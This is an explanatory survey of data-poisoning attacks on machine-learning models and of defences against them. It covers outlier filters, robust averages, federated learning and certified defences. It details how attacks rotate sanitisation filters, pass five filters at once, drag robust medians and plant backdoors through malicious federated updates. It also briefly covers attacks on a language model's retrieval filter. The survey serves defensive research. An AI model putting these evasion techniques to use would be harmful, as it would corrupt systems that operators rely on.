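Trying a filter against a list of known attacks can't rule out a better attack. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore looked for a limit that covers every attack of a given size. For any model θ, let

U(θ) = average loss of θ on the clean data + ε × largest loss of θ on any point that passes the filter

Suya and colleagues' limit on the error of a poisoned SVM has the same form, with the clean model as θ. Since the inequality holds for every θ, the analyst can look for the model that makes U smallest, which gives the tightest limit. With n clean points, the search goes as follows:

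1. Start with a model whose parameters are all zero.
2. Find the permitted point on which the current model has the largest loss, and add it to the attack.
3. Calculate U for the current model and remember the lowest value so far.
4. Adjust the model slightly to reduce its loss on the clean data plus ε times its loss on the new point.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the attack contains εn points.

The lowest U is an upper limit on the damage any attack can do, and the collected points form an actual attack. With an oracle filter and a convex loss (one where every local minimum is also a global minimum, such as the SVM's), the gap between this limit and the damage the attack does shrinks as the rounds increase. For an SVM, step 2 means finding the point furthest on the wrong side of the boundary that still lies inside the sphere and the slab, which standard optimisation software can do.

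The limit involves three approximations:

- It uses the loss on the clean training data in place of the loss on new data. This is reasonable if there is plenty of data and the model can't overfit much.
- It replaces the loss on the clean data with the loss on the clean and poisoned data together. This can only overstate the damage, because losses are never negative, but it may overstate it a lot if the model doesn't fit the poisoned points.
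- It assumes that the defender trains on all the clean points, although the filter discards some of them. This is wrong if the filter is so strict that it removes important clean data.

The calculation also requires the clean data, which an operator under attack doesn't have. Steinhardt and colleagues offer it as a way to compare filters at the design stage. It doesn't extend to neural networks, because their loss isn't convex.

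### Results with true and estimated centroids

They tested linear SVMs with a combined sphere and slab filter. They used the handwritten 1s and 7s (MNIST-1-7), the photographs of dogs and fish (Dogfish), and 25,000 reviews from the film website IMDB, which the classifier labels favourable or unfavourable.

| Dataset | Filter's centroids | Poisoning ratio ε | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
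| MNIST-1-7 | True | 0.3 | 1% | At most 4% |
| Dogfish | True | 0.3 | 1% | At most 4% |
| IMDB | True | 0.03 | 12% | 23% |
| MNIST-1-7 | Estimated | 0.3 | 1% | 40% |
| Dogfish | Estimated | 0.3 | 1% | 22% |

When the filter used the true centroids, the two image datasets were very hard to poison. The highest error from any attack tried was 4%, and the calculated upper limits were 7% for MNIST-1-7 and 10% for Dogfish. The film reviews were vulnerable even with the true centroids. They have 89,527 features, one for each distinct word, and most words are of little use in telling whether a review is favourable. Each irrelevant word gives the attacker another direction in which to move a point without separating the classes any further.

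Estimating the centroids from the poisoned data completely changed the results for the images. The attack placed almost all of its points in one spot, which pulled the estimated centroid towards them and rotated the slab.

For example, suppose class A's centroid is at (0, 0) and class B's is at (10, 0), with 100 clean points in each class. The filter for class A is a sphere of radius 14 and a slab that extends 3 on either side of the centroid. The sphere is wide because real data would have many more than two features. With ε = 0.3, the attacker has 60 points and puts them all at (12, 13.3) with the label A.

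An oracle filter would reject the 60 poisoned points, which lie 17.9 from A's true centroid and 12 from it along the line between the classes. But a real filter uses the average of all 160 points labelled A, which is about (4.5, 5). The line from there to B's centroid is at about 42 degrees to the old one, and the slab turns with it. The poisoned points are now only 11.2 from A's estimated centroid and almost exactly at right angles to the new line, so their slab distance is close to zero. The filter on distance from the centroid and the slab filter both keep all 60, even though they lie further to the right than B's centroid.

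This takes a lot of poison. With ε = 0.03 the attacker has only six points. To pass the slab filter that far to the right, the points would have to lie about 40 from A's centroid, where the sphere filter would reject them. Steinhardt and colleagues likewise found that the estimated filter protected both image datasets as long as ε was at most 0.05.

### Passing five filters at once

A 3% attack can't turn the slab much, but on some datasets it can succeed anyway. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) designed attacks to pass five kinds of filter, because an attacker may not know which one the operator will use.

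| Filter | A point is suspicious if | Why the poisoned points pass |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere | It is far from its class centroid | The attacker keeps them inside the sphere |
| Slab | It is far from its centroid along the line between the classes | The attacker keeps them inside the slab |
| Loss | A model trained on all the data fits it badly | The poisoned model fits them well |
| SVD (singular value decomposition) | It lies far outside the main directions in which the data varies | A cluster of poisoned points pulls those directions towards itself |
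| Nearest neighbours | Its fifth-nearest neighbour is far away | Its neighbours are other poisoned points |

The last three filters are vulnerable because the attacker can put many points in the same place. Koh and colleagues proved that if the permitted region for each class is convex, meaning that it has no dents or holes, an attacker targeting a two-class SVM can use copies of just two points, one for each class, to produce any model that many different points could produce. A filter that deletes exact duplicates doesn't help much, because the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy.

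Evading the loss filter takes more planning, because the filter depends on the model that training will produce. Two of the three attacks therefore begin by choosing that model. The attacker takes test examples that the clean model already fits poorly, reverses their labels, adds copies of them to the clean data and trains on the result. This gives a "decoy" model that makes many errors on new data but still fits the clean training data fairly well. The attacker then looks for permitted points that the decoy fits well and that push training towards it. In the faster version, these points must cancel the clean data's pull away from the decoy. Lu and colleagues later used the same condition to attack neural networks.

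In the tests, the defender trained each filter on the clean and poisoned data together and discarded the most suspicious 5% of each class. Poisoning at a ratio of 3% raised the error of a linear SVM from 3% to 24% on the Enron emails, from 12% to 29% on the film reviews and from 1% to 8% on Dogfish. It hardly affected the error on MNIST-1-7. With all ten digits, the error rose from 7.5% to 13.7% with the loss filter and to 15.2% with the sphere filter. The attacks also took little computing time. On the emails, the fastest one reached an error of 17% after 27 seconds, while a gradient-based method took nearly five hours.

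The attacker in these tests knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. Without the test data, the most robust attack produced a final error of 19.0% on the emails instead of 23.7%, and the gradient method produced 10.9% instead of 18.3%. When the defender trained with a different loss or made only a single pass over the data, the loss filter removed much of the damage, but the other four filters did not.

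The filters did much better against attacks that weren't designed to pass them, and they defeated every earlier attack that Koh and colleagues tried. Reversing the labels of well-chosen emails, for example, raised the error by only two percentage points, even when the sphere filter was the only defence. When Koh and colleagues ran the gradient method without clustering its points, the loss and SVD filters kept the error to 11% or less. A filter is therefore worth having against attackers who don't know about it, but testing it against them gives little evidence of how well it will stop an attacker who does.

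Koh and colleagues doubt that a better outlier detector would solve the problem, because an attacker could shift the average of the data even if the detector described normal data perfectly. If a feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, a point at 4 is unremarkable, since about one clean point in 44 lies at least that far to the right. Yet adding ten points at 4 moves the centroid of 100 clean points by 0.36. Only their number distinguishes these points from clean data, and robust estimates of the centroid can exploit this.

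### Letting time slices vote

Another kind of filter looks at when points arrive. In 2008, Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, in *Casting out Demons*, proposed a way to clean the training traffic of intrusion detectors, based on the idea that any particular attack appears only briefly. They divide the traffic into slices of a few hours and train a separate small detector, a *micro-model*, on each one. Every micro-model then votes on every packet, with 0 for normal and 1 for abnormal. The packet's score is the average vote, in some versions weighted by the amount of traffic behind each micro-model:

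keep the packet if its score ≤ V

If an attack occurs in only a few slices, the micro-models from those slices may classify it as normal, but the others outvote them. The method works as long as the share of poisoned micro-models is below 1 − V.

Cretu and colleagues tested this on 500 hours of traffic from three servers. They used the first 300 hours to build 100 micro-models, the next 100 to train the final detector and the last 100 to test it. They tested two existing detectors, Anagram and Payl, which Kloft and Laskov describe as special cases of centroid detection with suitable measures of distance. Without cleaning, Anagram learned the attacks in its training data as normal and later detected none of them. With cleaning, it detected all of them, and its false alarm rate stayed below 0.4%. Payl improved less. Depending on the server, it detected between 0% and 64% of attack packets without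 cleaning and between 61% and 87% with it.

They also tested a case that breaks the assumption by adding the same attack packet to every slice and to the final training data. Anagram's detection rate fell from 100% to between 29% and 38%, and the packets it still detected presumably came from other attacks. The threshold V was 0.35, so if votes were weighted equally, the attacker would have needed to poison only 65 of the 100 slices. That could take 65 packets over twelve and a half days, plus at least one in the final training data.

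Their remedy is for several sites to share models of the traffic that each has found abnormal, so that a site under constant attack can learn from sites that saw the same attack only briefly. An attacker would then have to poison all the sites at once, which is harder. But the remedy only works if the same attack also turns up at other sites, and points designed to move one server's centroid may never appear anywhere else.

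Kloft and Laskov object that the 2008 experiments showed only that the method removes small amounts of *unintentional* attack traffic. They also object that it cleans the data before training starts, whereas their detector learns continuously. The first objection is more serious, because an attacker who drags a centroid sends points steadily until it has moved far enough. Every slice therefore contains roughly the same share of poison, and the micro-models have no clean majority.

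Kloft and Laskov acknowledge that the second objection is partly out of date. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection via Self-Calibration and Dynamic Updating*, by Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, extended the method to detectors that keep learning, using earlier micro-models to clean later traffic. This might help against a slow attack, since a point on the edge of today's ball may lie well outside last month's. But the old micro-models would also vote against real changes in normal traffic.

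### Filters for a learner that never stops

In *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019) studied filters for a classifier that updates after every example. They assumed that the attacker knows the filter but can't move it, because the defender computes the centroids once, from clean initial data.

Their classifier is a logistic regression with weights w, and it labels a point x by the sign of w · x. Each accepted example pushes w towards x if its label is +1 and away from x if its label is −1. The attacker wants to push w to a chosen target, such as the exact opposite of the correct model. Whether this is possible depends on which directions of push the filter allows:

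- A filter that only limits the length of x allows pushes in every direction. The attacker can always get as close to the target as desired, and the number of points needed grows only with the logarithm of the precision.
- A sphere around a class centroid also allows pushes in every direction if it contains the origin (the point where all features are zero). If both spheres are small enough, some targets become impossible to reach.
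- If the origin lies between the two slabs, every accepted point pushes w at least partly in the direction from the negative centroid to the positive one. No number of poisoned points can then turn the model round.

Wang and colleagues tested these filters on breast cancer records, two pairs of image classes and film reviews. The slab was the strongest, and often stopped the attack completely while keeping 70% to 80% of the clean examples. An attacker can get past the slab by turning it, as happened on MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish, but the attacker in these tests couldn't change its direction.

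A strict filter also slows learning. When the attacker supplied 10% of the stream, most filters gave the lowest error when they kept 70% or 90% of the clean examples. Stricter filters removed too much useful data, and looser ones let in too much poison.

Attacks also caused more errors when the task was harder to learn. Wang and colleagues give two extreme cases in which the filter limits only the length of x and the attacker may add one point for every ten clean ones. If there is a single feature and its sign is the label, the attacker can't cause errors on more than 10% of the clean examples, because each clean example contains all the information the classifier needs. If there are 10,000 features and each clean example contains information about only one, the attacker can almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million clean examples. The real data followed the same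 pattern, with the fewest errors on the breast cancer records (nine features) and the most on the film reviews.

The slab's fixed direction protects the classifier only until normal data changes and the operator has to recompute the centroids.

### How much trusted data does a filter need?

If the operator has a sample known to be clean, the filter can compute its centroids from that sample, and the attacker can no longer turn the slab. A small sample is enough. With 100 trusted examples per class, the estimated centroid is typically only a tenth as far from the true centroid as a single point is. The remaining error is random, and the attacker can't control it.

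Other filters need more verified examples. According to the survey of earlier defences in *SAGE* (2026), some use 100 and several use 1,000. One, De-Pois, uses 20% of the training data by default, which is 10,000 images on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy falls from roughly 0.9 to 0.7 as that share shrinks towards 0.5%, or 250 images.

Finding clean examples automatically is difficult too. *SAGE* cites a test of five selection criteria on CIFAR-10 in which none picked out clean data precisely enough, and several did worse than random selection under at least one attack. People can check examples by hand, but Koh and colleagues warn that these checks may miss correctly labelled poison. They also point out that an operator with a large trusted dataset could train on that alone.

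A filter that uses the true centroids can still fail, as it did on the film reviews. Computing the centroids from a trusted sample stops the attacker from moving the filter, but the attacker can still place poisoned points close enough to the centroids to pass it.

### Recent filters and attackers who know them

Many newer filters are designed to detect backdoors, and their published results are often strong. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (2026) describes a filter that groups recordings by similarity and discards suspicious groups. In most tests it removed over 98% of the poisoned recordings, and it never removed more than 8% of the clean ones.

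But removing 98% of the poison may not stop a backdoor, which depends more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the training data. In one test, removing 99% left 54 poisoned recordings, so removing 98% would have left about 108. The same study found that a few dozen were enough to raise the attack's success rate sharply.

*TraceGuard* (2026) filters the pairs of images and captions used to train models that handle both. It automatically sets how much data to remove, and it suppressed a wide variety of attacks in tests with 19 configurations. The limitations listed in its conclusion include attacks adapted to the filter and the removal of harmless examples when the data contains no poison.

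*Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) did test attackers who knew the filter, although its filter screens the documents that a language model looks up before answering, not training data. These attackers succeeded up to 35% of the time, less often than attackers did without the filter. They needed about 1,000 times as much computing time as the basic attack, plus access to the model's internals and the exact harmless documents it would retrieve.

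## Can the centroid be replaced by an average that a minority cannot drag?

An operator can summarise the training data in a way that limits the influence of any small group of points, instead of filtering out suspicious ones. Statisticians have studied such *robust* estimates since the 1960s. They work very well for a single feature, but with hundreds of features the obvious versions lose most of their protection and the better ones need a lot of data.

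### One feature

Suppose there are nine clean values: 1, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 10, 11 and 13. Their mean and their median (the middle value) are both 7. A *trimmed mean*, which drops some values at each end and averages the rest, is also 7 if it drops two at each end. The attacker now adds values of 1,000.

| Planted values | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 1 | 106.3 | 7.7 | 7.5 |
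| 2 | 187.5 | 8.4 | 8 |
| 3 | 255.3 | 132.4 | 9 |
| 8 | 474.3 | 466.1 | 13 |
| 9 | 503.5 | 504.2 | 506.5 |

The *breakdown point* of an estimate is the smallest share of the data an attacker must control to move it as far as they like. For the mean of a large dataset this is practically zero, because one point is enough. For a trimmed mean it is the share trimmed from each end, and for the median it is one half. Robust averages can't do better than one half, because an attacker with most of the data can make the clean points look like the outliers.

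The *influence function* describes the effect of a very small attack. It gives the shift caused by placing a tiny share ν of the data at x, divided by that share:

IF(x) = the limit, as ν → 0, of [estimate with a share ν at x − clean estimate] / ν

The influence function of the mean at a point x is x minus the mean, which grows without limit as x moves away. For the median of normally distributed data, its size is about 1.25 standard deviations however far away x is. For a trimmed mean, its size grows until x reaches the trimmed region and then stays constant.

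A minority has limited influence on the median but can still move it. In the earlier example of a feature with a standard deviation of 2, ten points planted at 4 moved the mean of 100 clean points by 0.36. They move the median by about 0.25, which is not much better. If the attacker plants them at 1,000 instead, the mean moves by 91 and the median still moves by only about 0.25. The median therefore helps most against extreme values, which a filter could also catch.

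Some error is unavoidable. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) explains why with two bell curves whose centres differ slightly. Whichever curve the clean data follows, an attacker can add points where the other is higher. The two resulting mixtures can be identical, so nobody can tell which centre is the true one. For bell-shaped data, the attacker can always cause an error roughly proportional to ν, however much data is collected.

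### Many features

The *coordinate-wise median* takes the median of each feature separately and combines the medians into one point. It is easy to compute, and each coordinate is off by only about ν standard deviations. But the attacker can push all d coordinates at once, so by Pythagoras's theorem the total error grows as ν√d.

Suppose there are 100 independent features, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker supplies 10% of the data. Every planted point has the value 1 in every feature. About one clean value in six is higher than that, so the planted values don't look unusual in any single feature. The planted points also lie √100 = 10 from the true centroid, like a typical clean point, so a sphere filter doesn't remove them. But they all deviate in the same direction, whereas the clean points' deviations cancel out, so the mean moves 0.1 in each feature,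 a total distance of 1. The coordinate-wise median does worse, moving about 0.14 in each feature, a total of 1.4.

The *geometric median* treats each point as a whole. It is the position y that minimises the sum of the distances to all the data points:

minimise ‖x₁ − y‖ + ‖x₂ − y‖ + … + ‖xₙ − y‖

Standard optimisation methods can find the geometric median efficiently. If every data point pulled with the same force, however far away it was, the geometric median would be the point where the forces balance. For the mean, the force would grow with distance. One distant point therefore has little effect on the geometric median, and the breakdown point is again one half.

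The weakness appears when the clean points lie far away in many different directions. If y moves a small distance t towards the planted points, each clean point still pulls mostly sideways, and only about t/√d of its force pulls y back. The forces balance when

(1 − ν) t/√d = ν, or t = ν√d / (1 − ν)

In the example, this is a shift of about 1.1, slightly more than the shift in the mean. In *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance*, Lai, Rao and Vempala (2016) prove that the error can grow in proportion to ν√d.

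Neither of these medians would therefore protect a centroid detector much better than the mean does in many dimensions. The detector's acceptance rule already limits the shift of the mean to ν radii in one round of training. The radius has to be about √d for the detector to accept most innocent points, so this limit is about ν√d, and the attacker can move either median about as far.

Another generalisation, Tukey's median, is based on the data viewed from every direction. It keeps the error close to ν in any number of dimensions, but computing it is NP-hard in general.

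### Finding the direction of the attack

In 2016, two groups independently found practical ways round this problem. Both rely on the fact that planted points can only move the mean far if they line up, and points that line up increase the variance in that direction. If a share ν of the data moves the mean by δ, the planted points must lie δ/ν away on average in that direction. They therefore add at least

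ν (δ/ν)² = δ²/ν

to the variance. In the example with 100 features, the variance along the direction of the attack rises from 1 to 9.9, although it barely changes in any single feature.

*Spectral filtering* searches for such a direction. It first appeared in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016), and the same six researchers made it practical a year later. It works as follows:

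1. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix, a table of how much each pair of features varies together.
2. Use the matrix to find the direction in which the data varies most.
3. If the variance in that direction is about what clean data would have, return the mean.
4. Otherwise, measure how far each point lies from the centre in that direction, and remove the points in the tails if there are more of them than clean data would produce.
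5. Start again with the remaining points.

The filter also removes some clean points, but the proof requires only that it remove more poisoned points than clean ones. It doesn't have to find every poisoned point either. Those scattered in random directions may look exactly like clean ones, but they do little harm because their effects on the average largely cancel out.

Lai and colleagues instead start by removing distant points or reducing their weight. They then split the directions into a high-variance half and a low-variance half. The planted points can't have moved the mean far in the low-variance half, so they use the mean there. They repeat the process in the high-variance half until only one direction is left, where they take the median. They keep half of the directions each time, rather than only the most variable one, because that one may be a decoy. An attacker can place a few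 points far out on both sides of the centre, which raises the variance there without moving the mean, and line up the rest in another direction.

The table shows how the errors grow, leaving out constant factors and assuming a standard deviation of 1 in every direction.

| Estimate | Error | Assumption about the clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | ν√d | Each feature's median equals its mean |
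| Geometric median | ν√d | Roughly symmetric around the mean |
| Lai and colleagues | ν√(log d) | Bell-shaped, with equal spread in all directions |
| Spectral filter | ν√(log(1/ν)) | Tails no heavier than a bell curve's, and known variances |
| Spectral filter with a random threshold | √ν | A known limit on the variance in every direction |

The filter's error doesn't depend on the number of features. But the defender needs to know how much clean data varies, and to have a number of points roughly proportional to d/ν², or to d/ν for the last version.

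*Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) tested the filter with 10% contamination in 100 to 400 dimensions, using 100,000 to 400,000 points. The errors of the plain mean, the geometric median and a simple rule for removing outliers grew with the dimension. The filter's error almost matched that of the mean of the clean points alone, and was slightly lower than that of Lai and colleagues' method. The filter needed careful tuning, because a direct implementation of the 2016 algorithm removed no outliers in many realistic cases.

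They also tried a related filter on genetic data from 1,387 Europeans. Plotting this data along the two directions in which it varies most gives a rough map of Europe. A small number of planted points destroyed the map, and the filter largely restored it. But the filter also removed data from some real people, particularly from Eastern Europe and Turkey, which had only four people in the data. A network monitor with such a filter might similarly discard rare but legitimate requests.

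A lack of data is a more serious obstacle for the detectors and templates described earlier. Kloft and Laskov's web requests varied in about 250 important directions. With an attacker's share of 10%, d/ν² is 25,000, but their experiment used a window of only 250 requests. A face template made from ten images is far too small for the method. If it keeps only the latest ten images and the victim doesn't log in, six accepted fakes form a majority, and no robust average can help.

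### A robust detector for network traffic

A detector may learn more than a centre, and an attacker can also poison whatever else it learns. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied a detector that monitors an internet backbone with PCA, the method behind the face templates. The detector treats variation in the main directions of the traffic data as normal and raises an alarm when too much of a new measurement lies outside them.

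Their attacker wants to flood a victim with traffic without setting off the alarm. Beforehand, the attacker sends varying amounts of junk traffic, called chaff, along the route that the flood will take. PCA finds the directions with the most variance, so the chaff shifts those directions towards that route, and the detector then classifies the flood as normal variation. The attacker can also spread the chaff over many weeks and increase it slightly each time the detector retrains, which the researchers named the "Boiling Frog" attack.

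ANTIDOTE, their robust version, centres the data on the geometric median and measures spread by the *median absolute deviation* instead of the variance:

spread = 1.4826 × median of |rᵢ − median(r)|

Here r₁, r₂, … are the positions of the data points along a direction. The factor 1.4826 makes the result equal to the standard deviation for normally distributed data. The breakdown point is one half. There is no simple formula for the direction with the largest spread, so ANTIDOTE tries a grid of angles and refines the best one. It also sets its alarm threshold from a median and a median absolute deviation, using a distribution with heavier tails than the normal.

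They tested both detectors on traffic from Abilene, a US research network with 144 flows between its nodes. They trained each detector on one week of traffic and tested it on simulated floods in the next. According to Nelson's thesis, the PCA detector missed 3.67% of the floods without poisoning, and ANTIDOTE performed almost as well. When chaff raised the average traffic on the affected links by 10%, the PCA detector missed 28% if the attacker could see only one link, and 38% if the attacker knew all the traffic, including future traffic. Against the attacker who saw one link, ANTIDOTE missed about half as many floods as the PCA detector at each level of chaff.

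The difference was larger for slow attacks. When the poisoning grew by 2% a week, the PCA detector missed more than half of the floods after ten weeks, while ANTIDOTE missed fewer than 20%. When it grew by 5% a week, the PCA detector missed half after only three weeks. ANTIDOTE also missed more floods at first under the faster schedules, but after a few weeks it filtered more of the chaff out of its training data, so its miss rate fell. These slow attacks used simulated traffic with stable patterns, because the real traffic changed too much for PCA to work reliably from week to week, even without poisoning.

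ANTIDOTE only halved the misses in the one-week test, perhaps because the chaff affected so many measurements. The attacker who saw one link added chaff whenever that link's traffic was above average, which may be nearly half the time. A 10% increase in traffic can therefore bring the share of altered data points close to the breakdown point.

The attacks were also designed against PCA, the original detector. The attacker who knew all the traffic did the most damage to PCA and the least to ANTIDOTE, probably because that attack was fitted most closely to PCA. Nelson leaves open what the worst attack on ANTIDOTE would be.

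### Averages of model updates

In *federated learning*, many phones or organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. Each participant trains a copy on its own data and sends a server an update, a list of proposed changes to the model's parameters. The server averages the updates, so it computes a centroid in a space with as many dimensions as the model has parameters. A malicious participant can send the server any list of numbers, so it doesn't need to find training data that produces a harmful update.

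One extreme update can control a plain average, so researchers proposed robust rules for combining updates. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, showed how to get past them with small changes. The attackers first estimate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of honest updates for each parameter, using updates they have computed honestly from their own data. As *Effective and secure federated online learning to rank* (2024) explains, they then all send

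μ − zσ

where z depends on the numbers of honest and malicious participants.

Suppose there are 40 honest participants and ten malicious ones, and the server takes the median of each parameter. If the honest values follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, about 40% of them, or 16, lie more than 0.25σ below their mean. The attackers all submit the value 0.25σ below that mean. Their ten values and the 16 honest ones below them make up 26 of the 50, so the median equals the attackers' value. This shifts the median by 0.25σ in every parameter, while the plain mean would have shifted by only 0.05σ. In a model with a million parameters, the median's shifts combine to a Euclidean distance of 250σ.

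The malicious updates are also only about a quarter as far from the mean as honest updates, which differ from it by about σ in each parameter. Krum selects the update closest to its neighbours, so it would tend to choose a malicious one. *Cronus* (2019) explains that Krum and a related rule, Bulyan, were built for attackers who make at least one parameter extremely large, and attributes the attack's success to the high dimension of the updates.

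In Baruch and colleagues' experiments, corrupting 20% of the participants reduced a model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 50%, and none of the defences available at the time detected the attack. The method could also insert backdoors into models for CIFAR-10 and MNIST without reducing their accuracy.

Spectral filtering is designed to detect this kind of aligned shift, but a server rarely has enough updates for it. It needs about d/ν² participants, which is 25 million for a model with a million parameters and a malicious share of 20%. With only 50, random differences between honest updates can hide the attack. In the example, the attackers add a variance of about 10,000σ² along their shared direction. But each honest update lies about 1,000σ from the mean in its own direction, and that alone produces a variance of about 20,000σ² along that direction.

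### When more parameters help the attacker

A server or an ordinary training program can also apply a robust average to the gradients of individual training points. A point's gradient shows how the parameters should change to fit that point better, and training normally follows the average of all the gradients. Hoang (2024) proved in *The poison of dimensionality* that replacing this average with a geometric median can fail completely for logistic regression and for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of the features. The same is true of a *clipped mean*, which shortens every gradient above a certain length before averaging.

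Suppose there are H honest points, P poisoned points and D parameters, and the attacker wants the parameters to equal a target α. For linear regression with the geometric median, the attacker draws feature vectors from the same distribution as the honest data and labels each one with α's prediction. The features therefore look normal, and the poisoned points have zero gradient at α because α fits them perfectly.

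Honest points have non-zero gradients at α, and each pulls the geometric median away from zero with the same force. Hoang assumes that honest feature vectors are equally likely to point in any direction. Each gradient is parallel to its feature vector, so in many dimensions the honest pulls are nearly at right angles to one another and mostly cancel. On average, only 12/√D of each pull or less remains. The P zero gradients can hold the geometric median in place if

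12H/√D ≤ P, or D ≥ 144H²/P²

Allowing for random variation raises the requirement to D ≥ 169H²/P², or 169/ε² in terms of the poisoning ratio ε = P/H. For an attacker with one poisoned point per hundred honest ones, this is about 1.7 million parameters.

Against this particular attack, the plain average is much safer. With honest labels free of noise and plenty of data, ordinary linear regression would end up about 1% of the way from the true parameters to the attacker's target. With the geometric median, it can stay at the target itself. (A single extreme point can still defeat the plain average.)

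The theorem has several conditions:

- The attacker can choose both the features and the labels freely.
- The model has at least 1,024 parameters and no regularisation, the penalty on large parameters that many training methods add.
- There are at least 6,272 × D × ln D honest points.
- The result holds with a probability of at least 1 − 2/D over the random honest data.

The condition on honest points requires about 44 million of them even for the smallest permitted model, and about 150 billion for a model with 1.7 million parameters. Hoang describes a variant for smaller datasets, but it requires at least 728√(H ln D) poisoned points, which is more than the number of honest points unless there are several million honest points.

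The theorem also shows only that training will stay at the target if it gets there, not that training from an ordinary starting point will reach it.

Hoang's experiments suggest that large models are vulnerable with much less data. They used the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, which the theorem doesn't cover, and inserted harmful gradients directly instead of constructing poisoned data. With 5,000 honest points, two poisoned gradients seriously damaged linear regression with a trimmed mean. On MNIST and a similar set of clothing images, each with 60,000 training images, one poisoned gradient in every batch of 1,000 made the largest models perform very badly. Linear regression with a trimmed mean did best with all 5,000 parameters when there was no poisoning, and with fewer parameters as the poisoning increased.

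Hoang therefore recommends using fewer parameters when the data may be poisoned. Another suggestion is to average the gradients from each source, then combine those averages robustly. An honest source with many points would produce a more informative gradient, and an attacker would have to control many sources instead of adding many points. This would protect a model only if the attacker couldn't easily create new sources.

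Hoang expects a similar problem in neural networks but has no proof. The networks' gradients are unlikely to be spread evenly across all directions, so the attacker would probably need a larger model than the formula suggests.

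## Which defences come with a guarantee against any attack of a given size?

A certificate is a proof that no attack with up to a stated number of poisoned points can change a prediction. For a centroid detector that never discards data, the minimum number of points an attack needs gives such a guarantee. With 100 clean points, for example, no sequence of 39 attack points can get the target at (7, 2) accepted. Most learners have no formula for this minimum, so researchers design learners for which a certificate can be proved. Two earlier defences also limit the effect of a single point, but they have no certificate.

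### Testing each point before learning from it

Nelson tested the dictionary attack on the spam filter SpamBayes by adding 101 attack emails to 10,000 ordinary ones. The filter marked 37% of legitimate mail as spam or "unsure" when the attack emails contained the 90,000 most common words from Usenet discussion groups, and 96% when they contained every possible word.

Nelson's defence, *reject on negative impact* (RONI), tries out each new message before the filter learns from it:

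1. Draw a small training set and a separate quiz set from existing mail.
2. Train one filter with the new message and one without it.
3. Compare how many quiz messages each filter gets right.
4. Repeat with other sets, and reject the message if it lowers accuracy much more than ordinary messages do (by more than three standard deviations from their median effect).

Nelson used three pairs of sets, each pair with 100 training messages and 100 quiz messages. In a training set that small, one attack email has about as much weight as 101 among 10,000, so its effect is easy to see. RONI rejected every dictionary attack email. In a test with 1% contamination, the Usenet attack reduced the share of legitimate mail classified correctly to 47%, and RONI brought it back to 95%.

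Without an attack, RONI rejected about 3% of ordinary messages. The filter's accuracy on legitimate mail fell from 98% to 95%, though it recognised more spam (87% instead of 80%). RONI also has to train several filters for every new message, and it may reject the first examples of a new kind of spam.

RONI did much worse against the targeted version of the attack, which uses words from the one email the attacker wants blocked. The quiz messages rarely resemble that email, so they don't reveal the damage. RONI caught 7% of the attack emails when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker knew them all. In the second case, the filter still sent 66% of the targets to the spam folder and delivered 21%.

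Testing points one at a time also misses attacks whose points do harm only together. One point on the edge of a centroid detector's ball moves the centroid of 100 others by about a hundredth of the ball's radius, and an innocent request near the edge moves it just as far. Testing each alone would show practically no difference between them. The attack works because dozens of points push the centroid in the same direction.

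### Training many models on random samples

*Bagging* trains many models on different random samples of the data and combines their predictions. Each sample is usually as large as the original dataset, but repeats some points and leaves out others. In *Bagging classifiers for fighting poisoning attacks in adversarial classification tasks*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2011) argued that poisoned points are a kind of outlier, so bagging should reduce their influence, especially if unusual points are sampled less often. They tested it on a widely used spam filter and on an intrusion detector for web traffic, and called their preliminary results very promising.

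In ordinary bagging, though, a poisoned point has about a 63% chance of entering any one sample, so it reaches nearly two thirds of the models. Counting the models an attacker can influence therefore gives no useful guarantee.

### One point, one vote

Levine and Feizi (2020) solved this in *Deep Partition Aggregation* by using each training point to train only one model. They split the data into separate groups, trained a model on each group and combined the models' predictions by vote. A fixed rule assigns each image to a group using only the image itself, for instance the sum of its pixel values, so adding an image can't move any of the others to a different group.

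An added point changes the contents of one group, so it can change at most one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the leading class to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. Suppose 100 models vote 70 to 30. After 19 changed votes, the result is 51 to 49 and the prediction is unchanged. After 20, the vote is tied. Levine and Feizi break ties in favour of the class with the lower number, so the certificate covers 20 added points if the leading class has the lower number and 19 if it doesn't.

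The proof assumes that each poisoned point gives the attacker control of a whole model, so it holds even against an attacker with perfect knowledge. It also covers attacks that delete points. Altering a point counts as one deletion and one addition, so a certificate for 20 changes covers only 10 altered points.

Operators can calculate the certificate from the data they have, even if it is already poisoned. If the models vote 70 to 30 and no more than 19 points are poisoned, the prediction would have been the same without the poison. The bound of Steinhardt and colleagues requires the clean data, and it limits a model's average loss instead of protecting individual predictions.

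If the attacker can only change labels, the models can share features learned from all the images without their labels, so the system needs to divide only the labels among the models. This makes each model much more accurate. The table shows how many changes the certificates cover for at least half of the test images, which must also be classified correctly. GTSRB is a collection of German traffic sign images.

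| Data | Attacker can | Models | Certified changes | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Add or delete images | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% |
| MNIST | Add or delete images | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Add or delete images | 50 | 9 | 70.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Add or delete images | 250 | 5 | 55.7% |
| GTSRB | Add or delete images | 50 | 20 | 89.2% |
| MNIST | Change labels | 3,000 | 645 | 93.9% |
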